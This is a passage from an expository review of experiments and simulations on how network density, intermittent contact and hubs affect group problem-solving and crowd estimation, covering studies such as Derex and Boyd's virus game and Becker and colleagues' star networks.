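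Links are valuable in this model because it assumes that agents' skills are different, scattered at random and equally useful on average. A neighbor with the same skill reveals nothing new, so if all 16 agents had the same training, each would see about nine squares no matter how many others it asked. Akçakır and colleagues acknowledge that real specialties overlap and that some suit a problem better than others. Asking for help also carries no penalty in the main version of the model. When the researchers limited how many contacts an agent could consult at once, dense networks gained less but still outperformed sparse ones when agents mostly collaborated.

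They end by calling for an experiment that restricts people to copying, to see whether slower communication would then win. Brackbill and Centola had in effect already run it. Their players couldn't talk to each other and could only copy a teammate's model as it stood, and the slower network won all eight trials. So there is good experimental evidence that denser networks hurt performance when people copy, at least when they can't switch to a worse solution.

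The other half of the claim, that density helps when people collaborate, rests on the model. Akçakır and colleagues suggest that people in experiments like Mason and Watts's did more than copy. That is possible, since a player who sees a neighbor's square can search next to it instead of copying it. But players who share only their solutions aren't sharing skills as the model defines it, so Mason and Watts's result doesn't test this half of the claim.

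### Collaborate first, copy later

Compared with working alone, copying lowered the best result in this model and raised the average. The best result fell because copying made agents abandon places they would otherwise have kept searching from. The average rose because most agents working alone get stuck on low peaks.

Pure collaboration has the opposite fault, because some agents do very well but the others can't copy them. As p rose, the best member's result improved, the worst member's fell and inequality in the group grew. Whether that matters depends on the task. One engineer with a working design may be enough for the whole team, but a bee that finds flowers is of little use to the hive if the other bees find none. Even when agents copied on only one turn in ten, the average member eventually did about as well as in groups that mostly copied.

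Timing can remove most of the conflict. Akçakır and colleagues had groups collaborate for the first k of ten rounds and copy for the rest. With even one round of collaboration at the start, the fully linked group beat the group linked in a line on both the best and the average result. Its members had already explored much of what they could before copying began, so there was less variety worth protecting. A single round of copying then brought everyone up to the best result.

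In the line, a good solution may have to pass through more than a dozen agents. If the group switched to copying too late, the solution didn't reach everyone within the ten rounds, which lowered the average. The rule therefore needs dense links in both phases, first to bring in more skills and then to spread the best solution quickly. It also needs agents who can resist copying a visibly better colleague until the switch. Mason's social dilemma suggests that people may find this hard, because individuals gain by copying early.

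### Efficient compared with what?

A simpler difference between the two experiments that disagree most is what counted as an "efficient" network. In Mason and Watts's groups, each of the 16 players had three neighbors. At most six more players could be two steps away, which left at least six at a distance of three or more, so the average path was at least 2.2 steps in every network. In Brackbill and Centola's groups of ten, the average path was 1 step in the efficient network and 1.67 in the inefficient one. The network that did worse in 2012 because it was too slow was slow by both experiments' standards. But in seven of the eight trials in 2020, the slow network that did better had a shorter average path than any network Mason and Watts tested.

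Both results could then be right if groups do best at some intermediate speed. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo's simulations of agents choosing between two uncertain options suggest that they do, since all but the smallest groups did best with about 35% of the possible links. With very few links, members who have found the better option can't easily tell the others, but with very many, an unlucky early run can put everyone off the better option at once, leaving nobody to discover that it was bad luck. Mason and Watts's groups had 20% of the possible links. Brackbill and Centola's rings had 44%, or 21% in the group of twenty, and their fully linked groups had 100%.

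The experiments can't confirm this. Mason and Watts kept the number of links constant. Brackbill and Centola compared only two networks in each trial, which isn't enough to tell whether performance falls steadily as links are added or rises first and then falls. They chose the two extremes because Lazer and Friedman's model predicts a steady fall. The guessing game did include several networks that spread information at different speeds. On its harder problem, the small-world groups, with an average path of 2.61 steps, beat both the fully linked groups and the slower lattice. But the random network had almost the same average path as the small-world network and did worst of all.

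## Working apart and then comparing results

In the map search and the data science competition, people's links stayed open throughout. Real colleagues often work alone for a while, meet, and then work alone again. If groups get stuck because a good answer spreads before anyone has found a better one, they may be able to solve this by using their links less often instead of removing some. In two experiments with people, groups that spent time apart found better solutions than groups in constant contact.

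### A remedy that takes two lines of research

Derex and Boyd asked 144 students in Montpellier to invent a remedy for a virtual virus. The students played in groups of six for 72 trials of 25 seconds each. A remedy was a set of three ingredients, with repeats allowed, so the six starting ingredients made 56 possible remedies. Each remedy had a score, and players earned money according to their total score over all trials.

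The ingredients secretly belonged to two families. The scoring formula rewarded variety within a remedy but halved the score of any remedy that mixed families, so the two best starting remedies each used three different ingredients from one family. Each was worth 48 points and unlocked a new ingredient, A1 for one family and B1 for the other. The best remedy containing A1 unlocked A2, and the best one containing A2 unlocked A3. The B path worked the same way. After A3 and B3, the next ingredient on either path required a remedy that contained both.

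Players who had started on one path had a good reason to stay on it. By the formula, even the worst remedy containing A1 scores about 63 points. To start the B path as well, a player had to find the one remedy that unlocks B1. That remedy scores 48 points, and every failed attempt with the starting ingredients scores less.

Derex and Boyd compared two arrangements, with 12 groups in each. In the fully connected groups, players saw the remedies, scores and new ingredients of all five teammates after every trial. In the partly connected groups, players worked in three pairs and saw only their partner's results for the first 36 trials. The six players then took turns making one visit each to another pair. Each visitor joined the other pair for three trials, then returned to their own pair for three trials before the next player's visit.

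| Arrangement | Groups that reached A3 | Groups that reached B3 | Groups that reached both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Three pairs with visits | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 (58.3%) |

All seven groups that reached both then combined them. If the arrangement had made no difference, all seven would have come from the same arrangement about once in 220 times.

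The fully connected groups led early. In almost 70% of cases, players used a valuable new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so a group of six moved quickly along whichever path it found first. But these groups produced their best remedy after 35 trials on average and then developed no alternative, though half the game remained. The pairs were behind at that point and overtook them once the visits started.

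In one of the partly connected groups, pair 1 had gone down the B path, and pairs 2 and 3 had gone down the A path. A visitor from pair 3 gave pair 1 the recipe for A1. Later, a single visit from pair 1 to pair 2 let pair 1 reach A3 and pair 2 reach B3. But when pairs 2 and 3 first met, neither gained anything, because both had made the same discoveries.

In the data science competition, people who copied a teammate's model lost their own, but here a player who learned to make B3 still had A3. Contact did harm only because it drew everyone to the path that was ahead, so nobody was left to discover the other one.

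Separation didn't guarantee variety either. Five of the partly connected groups failed, and in three of those, all the pairs happened to follow the same path. If each pair picks one of two paths at random, we would expect this in a quarter of groups, or three out of twelve. In the other two failed groups, the pairs started on different paths, but the slower pair saw a better remedy during a visit and switched before its own path had produced anything worth keeping.

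The experiment had only two arrangements, so it can't show whether opening all the links after trial 36 would have worked as well as the visits did. The task was also designed to make variety valuable. In *Studying long-term evolutionary processes over short time scales*, Derex and Brand advise experimenters to choose tasks that are too hard to solve in a few trials but easy enough for groups to improve on within a session. That is sensible, but results from such a task don't show how often real inventions depend on joining two separate lines of work.

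### Seeing other people's routes every third round

*How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) tested the effect of contact at intervals. Players saw a map of 25 cities and looked for the shortest route that visited them all and returned to the start. They had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds each and earned 50 cents for every round in which they submitted a shortest possible route. The problem is rugged because changing one leg of a route means changing others.

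The players worked in groups of three. Some saw their teammates' latest routes in every round, some saw them only in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and some never saw them.

| When players saw teammates' routes | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Average excess distance (every third round = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 1.42 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 1 |
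| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 0.91 |

The last column covers all submitted routes and shows roughly how much longer they were than the shortest one. The figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for the map, the players' skill and their prior practice.

Not all of these differences are statistically significant. Groups with contact every third round found the shortest route more often than groups in constant contact (p < 0.05, after similar adjustments), but their lead over the isolated groups, 48.3% against 44.1%, was not significant. The best route in a constant-contact group was worse than the best route in either of the other treatments (p < 0.001 for both), which did not differ significantly from each other. Average routes were better with either kind of contact than in isolation (p < 0.001), but the small advantage of constant over intermittent contact was not significant.

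Intermittent contact did about as well as isolation on the best result and about as well as constant contact on the average. The experiment shows that a group can get a good average without giving up a good best result, though it doesn't show that intermittent contact beat isolation at finding the best answer.

Isolated groups tried significantly more routes than intermittent groups (p = 0.01), but their best routes were no better. Many different solutions are of limited use to a group if nobody can compare them.

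### Why even the leader gains

In the intermittent groups, teammates' routes became less alike while they worked alone and more alike when they could see one another's routes. Players made their largest improvements in the rounds with contact. Players who were behind could improve by copying a better route, but the player in the lead, who had no better route to copy, also improved most in those rounds.

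A leader can learn from a worse route if its mistakes are in different places. Suppose the leader's route is perfect in the north of the map but wasteful in the south, while a teammate's is longer overall but gets the south right. The leader can improve by copying the southern part of the teammate's route. If the teammate had copied the leader one round earlier, both routes would have the same flaw in the south and the leader would learn nothing.

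Bernstein and colleagues checked this by counting the correct legs that appeared in a teammate's route but not in the leader's. Leaders with intermittent contact saw more of these legs than leaders with constant contact. Isolated groups had even more, but their leaders couldn't see them. Leaders in the intermittent groups also made their routes more like their teammates' in the contact rounds, as we would expect if they were borrowing parts. These comparisons come from fitted curves rather than raw counts, so they support the explanation but don't measure the size of the effect precisely.

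Someone who borrows part of another person's route while keeping their own is collaborating rather than copying. The intermittent groups did some searching separately before anyone could copy, like the simulated groups of Akçakır and colleagues that collaborated first and copied later.

### When people can reload their own best work

Bernstein and colleagues ran a second set of trials in which the screen also showed each player their own best route so far. Players could reload that route with one click, then edit it or submit it again. Most office software has a similar feature, but it may not always help.

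It had much the same effect as constant contact with other people. The average route got better in all three treatments, but the number of different routes tried fell by 20% in the isolated groups, 29% in the intermittent groups and 25% in the groups with constant contact (p < 0.001 for each). People who could return to a good route with one click had less reason to start from somewhere else.

The three treatments then found the shortest route almost equally often, in 38.1%, 39.3% and 39.1% of trials. The rate for the intermittent groups fell by nine percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but the best route in those groups got significantly worse. Most of the leaders' extra improvement in the contact rounds also disappeared.

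Bernstein and colleagues explain the pattern by looking at players who were close to the answer, with 22 or 23 of the 25 legs correct. A group needs its members to get that close and then keep trying. Multiplying the rates at which these two things happen gives the number of improvements from close range per 1,000 rounds.

| Contact | Saved route? | Rounds spent close to the answer | Chance of improving from there | Improvements per 1,000 rounds |
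|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 8.0% | 7.1% | 5.7 |
| Every third round | No | 10.6% | 8.9% | 9.4 |
| Every round | No | 18.5% | 2.9% | 5.4 |
| Never | Yes | 11.0% | 4.3% | 4.7 |
| Every third round | Yes | 17.8% | 2.2% | 3.9 |
| Every round | Yes | 21.6% | 2.2% | 4.8 |

Players in constant contact were close to the answer more than twice as often as isolated players, but then mostly stayed there. With saved routes, the intermittent groups also got close more often but improved from there only a quarter as often. Without saved routes, multiplying the rate of being close by the rate of improving from there gives about the same result for isolation and constant contact. But the isolated groups found the shortest route more often, so some of their successes must have come from further away.

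Bernstein and colleagues conclude that designers should build software that sometimes hides colleagues' work, and even a person's own earlier work. This recommendation goes somewhat beyond their evidence, which comes from groups of three strangers working for 14 minutes. They tested a single interval and expect the best one to vary with the problem and the network. They also expect no benefit on smooth or extremely rugged problems, the same two limits that Herrmann and colleagues found for slow networks.

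### How far to split a group

In these experiments, working apart did not make anyone forget anything important. The virus game recorded every new ingredient and how to make it. Outside the laboratory, a skill can vanish when the few people who have it die or teach it badly. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, give the example of prehistoric Tasmania, whose people apparently lost bone tools and warm clothing after the island was cut off from the Australian mainland.

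In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) simulated this danger with 600 agents divided into 1, 5, 10 or 60 equal groups. Inventions form a branching tree. Item A can lead to AA or AB, each of those leads to two more, and an item's level is the number of steps it took to reach it. Each round, an agent has a 0.5% chance of inventing something that builds on its most complex item. It then copies items from the members of its own group and has a 1% chance of spending the next round visiting another group.

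Complex items are harder to copy because each level brings a 20% risk of error. An agent copies a ten-level item intact 11% of the time (0.8^10). The chance that at least one agent succeeds is 68% if ten try and 99.9% if sixty try, so small groups have trouble keeping the complex items they can invent.

Large groups have trouble inventing higher-level items if invention requires knowing a variety of items. In the model, an agent can build on an item of level C only if it knows about C^r different items or more. An agent that has followed one branch to level 5 knows five items, which is enough only when r is 1.

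| Value of r | Items needed to build on level 5 | Number of groups that reached the most complex items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 8 | 5 |
| 1.6 | 13 | 10 |

When invention didn't depend on variety, dividing the population only did harm. The more invention depended on variety, the more groups the population needed, but sixty groups of ten were never the best arrangement. In general, the population did best with the fewest divisions that still supplied enough variety. When r was 1.3, a small rate of copying errors also added variety and helped the undivided population, because a faulty copy sometimes started an agent on a new branch.

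Visits had to stay rare. With ten groups and r at 1.6, raising the chance of a visit from 1% to 10% per round made the groups more alike and their inventions less complex. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* describes a different model with a similar threshold. Three populations kept distinct sets of tools when migration was rare, but came to resemble one large population when migration was a hundred times more frequent.

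The value of r is an assumption that nobody has measured, so a laboratory director can't use the model to decide how many teams to form. The model does show why teams can be too isolated, which the virus experiment could not.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, after the Second World War, Go players used the widest variety of openings when they belonged to many small communities, and variety declined as they gathered in fewer, larger ones. That fits the first half of the argument, that separation preserves variety. But a count of openings doesn't measure how well people played, and much else changed over the same period, including the arrival of programs that played better than any human.

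### One person with more time

Another objection to experiments on how groups accumulate inventions concerns what the groups are compared with. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, reported that people in groups made more complex virtual objects than people who worked alone for the same amount of time. But six people who work for an hour put in six hours between them. Miton and Charbonneau (2018), in *Cumulative culture in the laboratory*, criticised such comparisons for not giving the lone worker as much time as the group's members spend in total.

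In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) replied by running that comparison with 570 students. The students combined materials into tools and used the tools to make virtual totem poles. Some worked alone for four 25-minute sessions on separate days, and began each session with a record of their own discoveries. Others formed chains of four, in which each person had one session and began with the previous person's record. Others worked side by side for one session, in groups of two or four.

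As the critics predicted, the people who had worked alone four times were well ahead of both the chains and the groups of four after 100 minutes of total work. They led the chains by 285 points (95% credible interval 147 to 423), in a game where a totem pole could be worth from 50 to 7,410 points.

Practice explains much of the lone workers' lead. Participants inherited recipes, not finished tools, so they had to rebuild the tools before they could invent anything new. By their last session, the lone workers took 3.2 minutes to do this, while the last members of the chains took 8.7 minutes to rebuild a smaller collection. The groups of four also repeated one another's work. Only 34% of the combinations a member tried were new to the group, compared with 45% in groups of two.

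Derex and colleagues accept the result but dispute that giving a lone person the same total time as a group makes a fair test. The lone person gets four times as much practice as anyone in the group and may also tire. Students who worked alone for 50 minutes without a break tried about 210 combinations in the first half and 176 in the second. To match the total time in one earlier experiment, a lone participant would have had to work for 640 minutes. Derex and colleagues add that groups matter because they get around the limits on what one person can learn and do in a lifetime, which no laboratory session can test.

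This is a reasonable defence of the experiments as studies of culture. Still, one practised person did better than four beginners, which is useful to know when deciding how to spend 100 minutes of paid work, although the group of four finished in 25 minutes and the lone worker needed four days. The objection doesn't affect the comparison of constant with intermittent contact, or the contrast between 0% and 58.3% in the virus game, where both arrangements had six people with 72 trials each.

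### Repeating the experiments, and choosing what to share

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either experiment with new participants in 2025 or 2026. Simulating the participants with language models would be cheaper, but so far it works poorly. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 social experiments based on classic human studies. The best model had a net score of 0.847 when it predicted the direction of each effect, but only 0.453 when simulated participants had to produce the effect by interacting.

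Simulation has been more useful for exploring new arrangements. In the virus game and the route problem, experimenters varied who could see whom and when, but they didn't select what to pass on according to what each player already knew. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026), Colas, Perez and colleagues, including Derex, simulated ten agents who combined elements to discover new ones, such as water and fire to make steam. They compared five standard arrangements, among them pairs with occasional visits modelled on the virus experiment, with programs that a language model wrote and refined. These programs could take account of what each agent knew, for example by sending a recipe only to agents who lacked one of its ingredients.

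With the best programs from five separate searches, groups discovered 33% more elements, on average, than with the best standard arrangement. This advantage disappeared when Colas and colleagues kept each program's schedule (who shared with whom, when, and how many recipes) but picked the recipes at random.

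## Estimating a number after seeing what others think

Two bad estimates can average out to a good one if their errors differ. Routes can't be averaged this way, which is partly why the groups in the last section needed time apart. Becker (2018) treats this difference as basic in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. Because averaging depends on differing errors, people who estimate numbers might seem to have even more to lose by comparing notes, and a well-known experiment from 2011 appeared to show that they do. Later work suggests that comparing notes is dangerous mainly when some people have far more influence than others.

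### Five guesses in a row

Lorenz and colleagues brought 144 students at ETH Zurich into a laboratory in sessions of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about Switzerland, such as how long its border with Italy is and how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question five times. On two questions, they saw only their own last answer between rounds. On two others, they also saw the group's average, and on the remaining two, they saw everyone's answers from all earlier rounds. Any answer within 40% of the truth earned money and closer answers earned more, so nobody gained by agreeing with the others.

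Lorenz and colleagues describe three ways in which feedback undermined the wisdom of the crowd. In the first, the "social influence effect", both kinds of feedback made the estimates much more alike without significantly reducing the pooled error. Neither the spread of the estimates nor the pooled error changed much when students saw no feedback.

The second is the "range reduction effect". Lorenz and colleagues sorted each group's twelve estimates and checked where the truth fell among them. A group scored 6 if the truth lay between the sixth and seventh estimates, and 0 if it lay outside the range. Feedback lowered the score by about one point, and seeing the group average lowered it more than seeing all the answers did. In the first section's example, guesses of 60, 80 and 130 became 85, 90 and 95 after a conversation, so the true value of 100 went from inside the range to outside it.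 A minister who asks several experts for a forecast could easily take close agreement among them as a sign of precision.

The third is the "confidence effect". Students rated their certainty after their first and last answers, and those who had seen other people's answers gained more confidence than those who hadn't.

These effects are less serious than they sound. The diversity prediction theorem implies that the students must have become more accurate on average, and Becker reports that Farrell confirmed this in a reanalysis of the same data. The students therefore had some reason to feel more confident, though the experiment can't show whether their confidence rose more than their accuracy justified. The range reduction effect is still a problem, but mostly for an outsider who treats the answers as independent. A minister who knew that the experts had conferred would have less reason to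 be misled.

### Two kinds of average

The result also depends on which average one uses. The usual one, the arithmetic mean, is the sum of the guesses divided by the number of guesses. The geometric mean of n guesses is the nth root of their product, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting back. For guesses of 20, 200 and 2,000, the arithmetic mean is 740 and the geometric mean is 200.

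Guesses about an unfamiliar quantity are often mostly too low, with a few too high by a factor of ten or a hundred. Those few dominate the arithmetic mean. The table shows averages of everyone's first guesses for three of the six questions.

| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 |
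| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 |

The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than the individual first guesses in only 21.3% of cases, so by that measure there was little wisdom of the crowd to undermine. On a logarithmic scale, the mean was closer in 77.1% of cases, so Lorenz and colleagues used logarithms to measure the spread of the guesses and the pooled error.

Measured this way, the pooled error fell slightly under social influence, especially when students saw the group average. Lorenz and colleagues explain this in a footnote as a side effect of their design. The screen showed the arithmetic mean, which was usually far too high, while the geometric mean of the guesses was somewhat too low, so the feedback pulled people up towards the truth. Someone who guessed 132 for the population density, saw an average of 2,644 and gave it a weight of 2% would have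 moved to 182, almost exactly the right answer.

That improvement was partly luck, since it depended on two errors in opposite directions. But the group's answer didn't get worse, so the case against social influence in this experiment rests on the narrower range and the extra confidence.

### Groups of forty with and without a hub

The twelve students in a session all had the same influence over what the others saw. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested what happens when one person has much more influence than the rest. They recruited 1,360 people online and ran 13 trials, each with two networks of forty people. In the decentralised network, everyone had four neighbours. In the centralised network, everyone was connected only to one randomly chosen person. The remaining 320 people, in eight control groups of forty,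 worked without any contact.

The participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal, the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people in a crowd wearing hats. They answered each question three times. Before the second and third answers, those in the networks saw the average of their neighbors' latest estimates. The table gives the error of the group's arithmetic mean, in standard deviations of the first answers.

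| Group | Error at first | Error after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Four neighbors each | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, hub's first answer in the direction of the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, hub's first answer in the other direction | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the decentralised networks, the spread of answers shrank from 0.96 to 0.55, a loss of diversity like the one in Zurich. But the group average improved in 12 of the 13 trials, and the average individual's error fell from 0.99 to 0.76. People who had no contact with others barely improved, so a second look at the picture can't explain the gains.

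The star networks did not reliably improve or get worse overall. Their average estimates moved towards the hub's. In the 57 tasks where the hub answered in time, the distance between the hub's first estimate and the group's average correlated at 0.92 with the later change in that average. The hub pulled the group towards the truth in 30 of these tasks and away from it in 27, about what chance would produce.

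Choosing a better hub would have been hard, because people who did well on one question were hardly more likely to do well on another. The average correlation was 0.04 for the counting questions and 0.03 for the percentages. The choice may be easier in groups where some members are experts on what they are estimating.

The hubs' own average error fell from 0.98 to 0.78, because each hub saw the average guess of 39 other people. Everyone else in the star saw a single person's guess and couldn't tell from the screen that it came from only one person.

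Lorenz and colleagues found no clear improvement in groups where everybody was equally connected. Becker argues that their groups were too small and too few to show one. In simulations based on the Zurich data, an experiment of that size could easily miss a gain like the one in the table.

### How the average moves

Becker and colleagues model each revision with a simple rule:

new estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average of neighbors' estimates

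The self-weight α ranges from 0, for someone who adopts their neighbors' average, to 1, for someone who ignores everyone else. In the experiment, more than 80% of revisions fell in this range, with an average α of 0.63 in the first revision and 0.74 in the second. In most of the rest, people moved away from their neighbors' average or went past it.

Suppose the truth is 100 and Ines, Jon and Kim guess 95, 65 and 50, which average 70. The table shows their estimates after one revision. Everyone has an α of 0.5 unless noted otherwise.

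| Who sees whom | Ines | Jon | Kim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guesses | 95 | 65 | 50 | 70 |
| Everyone sees everyone | 76.25 | 68.75 | 65 | 70 |
| The same, but Ines has an α of 0.9 | 91.25 | 68.75 | 65 | 75 |
| Star with Kim as the hub | 72.5 | 57.5 | 65 | 65 |
| Star with Ines as the hub | 76.25 | 80 | 72.5 | 76.25 |

When all three see one another's guesses and revise equally, the average stays the same. When Ines, who is nearly right, changes her guess only a little, the other two move towards her more than she moves towards them, and the average improves. With Kim as the hub, Ines and Jon see only Kim's guess, the worst of the three, so the average gets worse.

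People in the experiment did behave somewhat like Ines. Those with larger errors made larger revisions, even after Becker and colleagues controlled for how far each person's guess was from what the neighbors said (a partial correlation of 0.25). In decentralised networks, groups with a stronger tendency to do this improved more. In star networks, the tendency made no significant difference because the hub's influence outweighed it. Under the updating rule, with the average self-weights from the experiment, the hub's first guess would make up about 44% of the group's final average, compared with 2.5% for an equal share.

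Pilgrim and Becker give a more general condition. The group's average moves towards the truth when "calibration", the tendency of accurate people to have more influence, has a greater effect than "herding", the tendency of people with average opinions to have more influence. The average can also move too far. Even the most accurate member may be further from the truth than the average is, and a group that listens only to that member loses the benefit of different people's errors cancelling out.

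In *Solving problems in social groups*, a published comment on the experiment, Bruggeman (2017) relates it to groups that need an accurate idea of a solution to find resources or avoid threats. An accurate estimate may well be part of solving such a problem, but Becker warns in the dissertation against assuming that the same networks suit estimation and problem-solving. The main danger is a hub in estimation and too much efficiency in problem-solving, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation.

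### When an average needs a hub

A hub's influence can also protect a group from its most extreme guesses. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) models the group's final estimate as a weighted average of one randomly chosen person's guess, with weight ω, and the plain average of everyone's guesses, with weight 1 − ω. It then examines how often this weighted average is closer to the truth than the plain average is.

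Suppose the truth is 200, nine people guess 150 and the tenth guesses 5,150. The plain average is 650. If one of the nine becomes the hub and ω is one third, the group's estimate is about 483, which is still far from 200 but closer than 650. Nine of the ten people guessed 150, so a hub chosen at random improves the estimate 90% of the time.

Almaatouq and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with fifty people. The group with a hub was more often closer to the truth when guesses had a long tail of very high values or tended to be too high. The group without a hub was more often closer when guesses were close together and tended to be too low.

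They then reanalysed four published experiments, including the two described above, with 2,885 participants and 54 tasks. For each task, they checked whether a long-tailed curve (the log-normal) fitted the first guesses better than the symmetrical bell curve. In most tasks, the guesses had long tails. The more long-tailed the first guesses looked, the more likely a group's average was to improve after contact (p < 0.001). Contact was associated with lower error when the long-tailed curve fitted better, and with higher error when the bell curve did.

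This is good evidence that the first guesses matter, but weaker evidence in favor of hubs. The reanalysis compared groups that had contact with groups that didn't. It counted all groups with contact as centralised, even the decentralised networks of Becker and colleagues, because some people always end up more influential than others. A test of hubs would have to compare star networks with evenly linked groups on tasks with different kinds of first guesses.

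Counting how often a hub helps also leaves out how much harm it does when it fails. In the example with ten people, the tenth person becomes the hub one time in ten, and the group's estimate is then 2,150. Averaged over all ten possible hubs, the distance from the truth is 450, the same as without a hub, but the squared error more than doubles. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the best structure depends on which kind of error matters. Someone who collects the guesses can also ignore wild ones without a hub by using the median, which in this example is 150, or 50 away from the truth.

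### Seeing one number or eleven

A group can also communicate more by sharing more guesses with each member. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) asked 216 people, in groups of twelve, to estimate 42 quantities, from marbles in a jar to stars in the Milky Way. After a first guess, each person received information about 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 of the other members' guesses and then guessed again. Some groups saw these guesses listed in ascending order, some saw them in random order, and some saw only their geometric mean and the number of guesses it was based on.

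Individuals improved by about the same amount in all three treatments. Seeing eleven separate guesses helped them no more than seeing the average of the eleven. Seeing more guesses helped a little, but the benefit levelled off at around three to five guesses.

Although the results were similar, people followed an average more than they followed a list, and they followed it more when it came from more people. According to the fitted curves, those who changed their guess gave a weight of about 55% to an average of many people's guesses and 41% to one person's guess. The weight they gave an unsorted list stayed near 40% however many guesses it contained. Jayles and colleagues suggest that a list lets people see how much the others disagree, which makes them more cautious.

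Caution helped the group. In the two treatments with lists, the median guess moved slightly closer to the truth, while with averages it didn't move noticeably. People tend to underestimate large quantities, and participants gave more weight to others' guesses when those were higher than their own. This partly corrected the underestimates, especially with lists. Averages helped individuals in another way, by drawing everyone's guesses closer together.

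In the star networks that Becker and colleagues studied, the 39 people around each hub didn't know that the "average" on their screens was one person's guess. Given the finding that people respond to the number of guesses behind an average, they might have trusted it less if they had known, and a bad guess from the hub might have done less damage. Outside the laboratory, though, a hub often has a title or reputation that makes people listen more.

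In all these experiments, people exchanged only numbers. Messages could also include reasons, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Becker's review cites a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues in which discussion improved estimates and written feedback didn't, although others have since found gains from written feedback. Discussion also gives talkative and persuasive people more influence. Almaatouq and colleagues think this is why open discussion sometimes works better than exchanging numbers and sometimes worse.

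### Answering in turn

Everybody in the experiments described so far made a private guess first. Many real groups skip that step. Committee members speak one after another, and customers read existing reviews before writing their own.

Frey and van de Rijt (2020), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, asked people questions with two possible answers. When participants answered in turn and could see the earlier answers, their individual votes were more accurate on average, but the majority was wrong more often than when everyone voted independently. In the first four laboratory sessions, on 25 of the questions, majorities were right 78 times out of 100 when people answered in turn and 91 times when they answered independently. One later session ended in a tie, and in all the others majorities were right more often when people voted independently.

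Seeing others' answers can make individuals more accurate while making the majority less accurate. Suppose a hundred people would each be right 70% of the time on their own. If they vote independently, the majority is almost certain to be right. Suppose instead that they answer in turn, each following their own hunch until one answer is two votes ahead, after which everyone picks the leading answer. The right answer gets two votes ahead first with probability 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%. Nearly everyone is then right 84% of the time instead of 70%, but the majority is also right only 84% of the time, because the later votes just repeat what the first few people thought.

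Real people don't follow the leader so strictly. In a second experiment, held online, Frey and van de Rijt had 100 people answer the same question in turn. According to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary from the European University Institute, groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions. On difficult questions, if the first couple of people were wrong, the majority was still wrong after all 100 answers.

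Questions with two answers may be especially prone to this. A person who estimates a number can move part of the way towards the others, so the new estimate still reflects some of what that person knew, whereas a vote for the popular answer doesn't. Becker also notes that people who are confident about such questions tend to be right only when the majority is already right, so their stubbornness can make a wrong majority harder to overturn.

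Frey and van de Rijt point out that social information had helped in earlier experiments where people voted independently first and revised their votes afterwards. Collecting private answers first takes very little effort, and it gives the organiser independent answers to use if the discussion goes wrong.

### More links without a bigger hub

Answering in turn gives the first speakers the kind of influence that a star gives its hub, even if everyone can hear everyone else. In estimation, Centola regards centralisation as the network property that matters most. How much information flows through the network is a separate matter, and the updating rule shows why. If people in a connected network keep revising with fixed self-weights until they agree, each person's influence on the final answer is proportional to

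number of links / (1 − α)

Doubling everyone's links doubles every person's figure, so their shares of the total influence stay the same. The group agrees sooner, but on the same number. This fits Becker's simulations, in which neither the density of the network nor the average number of links changed the results. But in a star where everyone has the same α, the hub has as many links as all the others combined, so it gets half of the total influence whether the group has three members or forty.

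Adding links can even undo the damage. With Kim as the hub, the average of the three guesses fell from 70 to 65. One more link, between Ines and Jon, would have kept it at 70. A group that relies too much on one columnist, manager or AI model may therefore need more communication among its other members, whereas Lazer and Friedman's problem-solvers needed less communication.

More frequent contact can shift the group's average, because each round gives stubborn people another chance to pull the others towards them. When Ines has an α of 0.9, the average rises from 70 to 75 after one revision and to about 84 if the group continues until everyone agrees. If Kim is the stubborn one instead, the average falls to 66 and eventually to about 59. Whether a group should keep talking depends on whether its most stubborn members know the most. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues they usually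 did, though only by a modest margin.

The argument about density still needs a direct test on people, because none of these experiments varied the number of links while keeping everyone's influence equal. Becker and colleagues' decentralised networks had 80 links and their star networks had 39, so they differed in density as well as centralisation. The Zurich groups that saw everyone's answers were in effect fully linked, and their pooled error didn't rise, which is consistent with the rule. But those groups were smaller and answered different questions.

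## Gathering facts: a firm's email and a detective puzzle

People who compare estimates exchange only their conclusions, but colleagues also share facts, such as a change to a client's job description or a candidate's willingness to move to Denver. These facts may be new to the listener, so frequent contact could make what people know more varied, not less. Studies of office email and experiments with detective puzzles offer some support for this idea. But in the puzzles, the links that helped people find facts also drew them towards the same explanations.

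### Why a close colleague may bring more news

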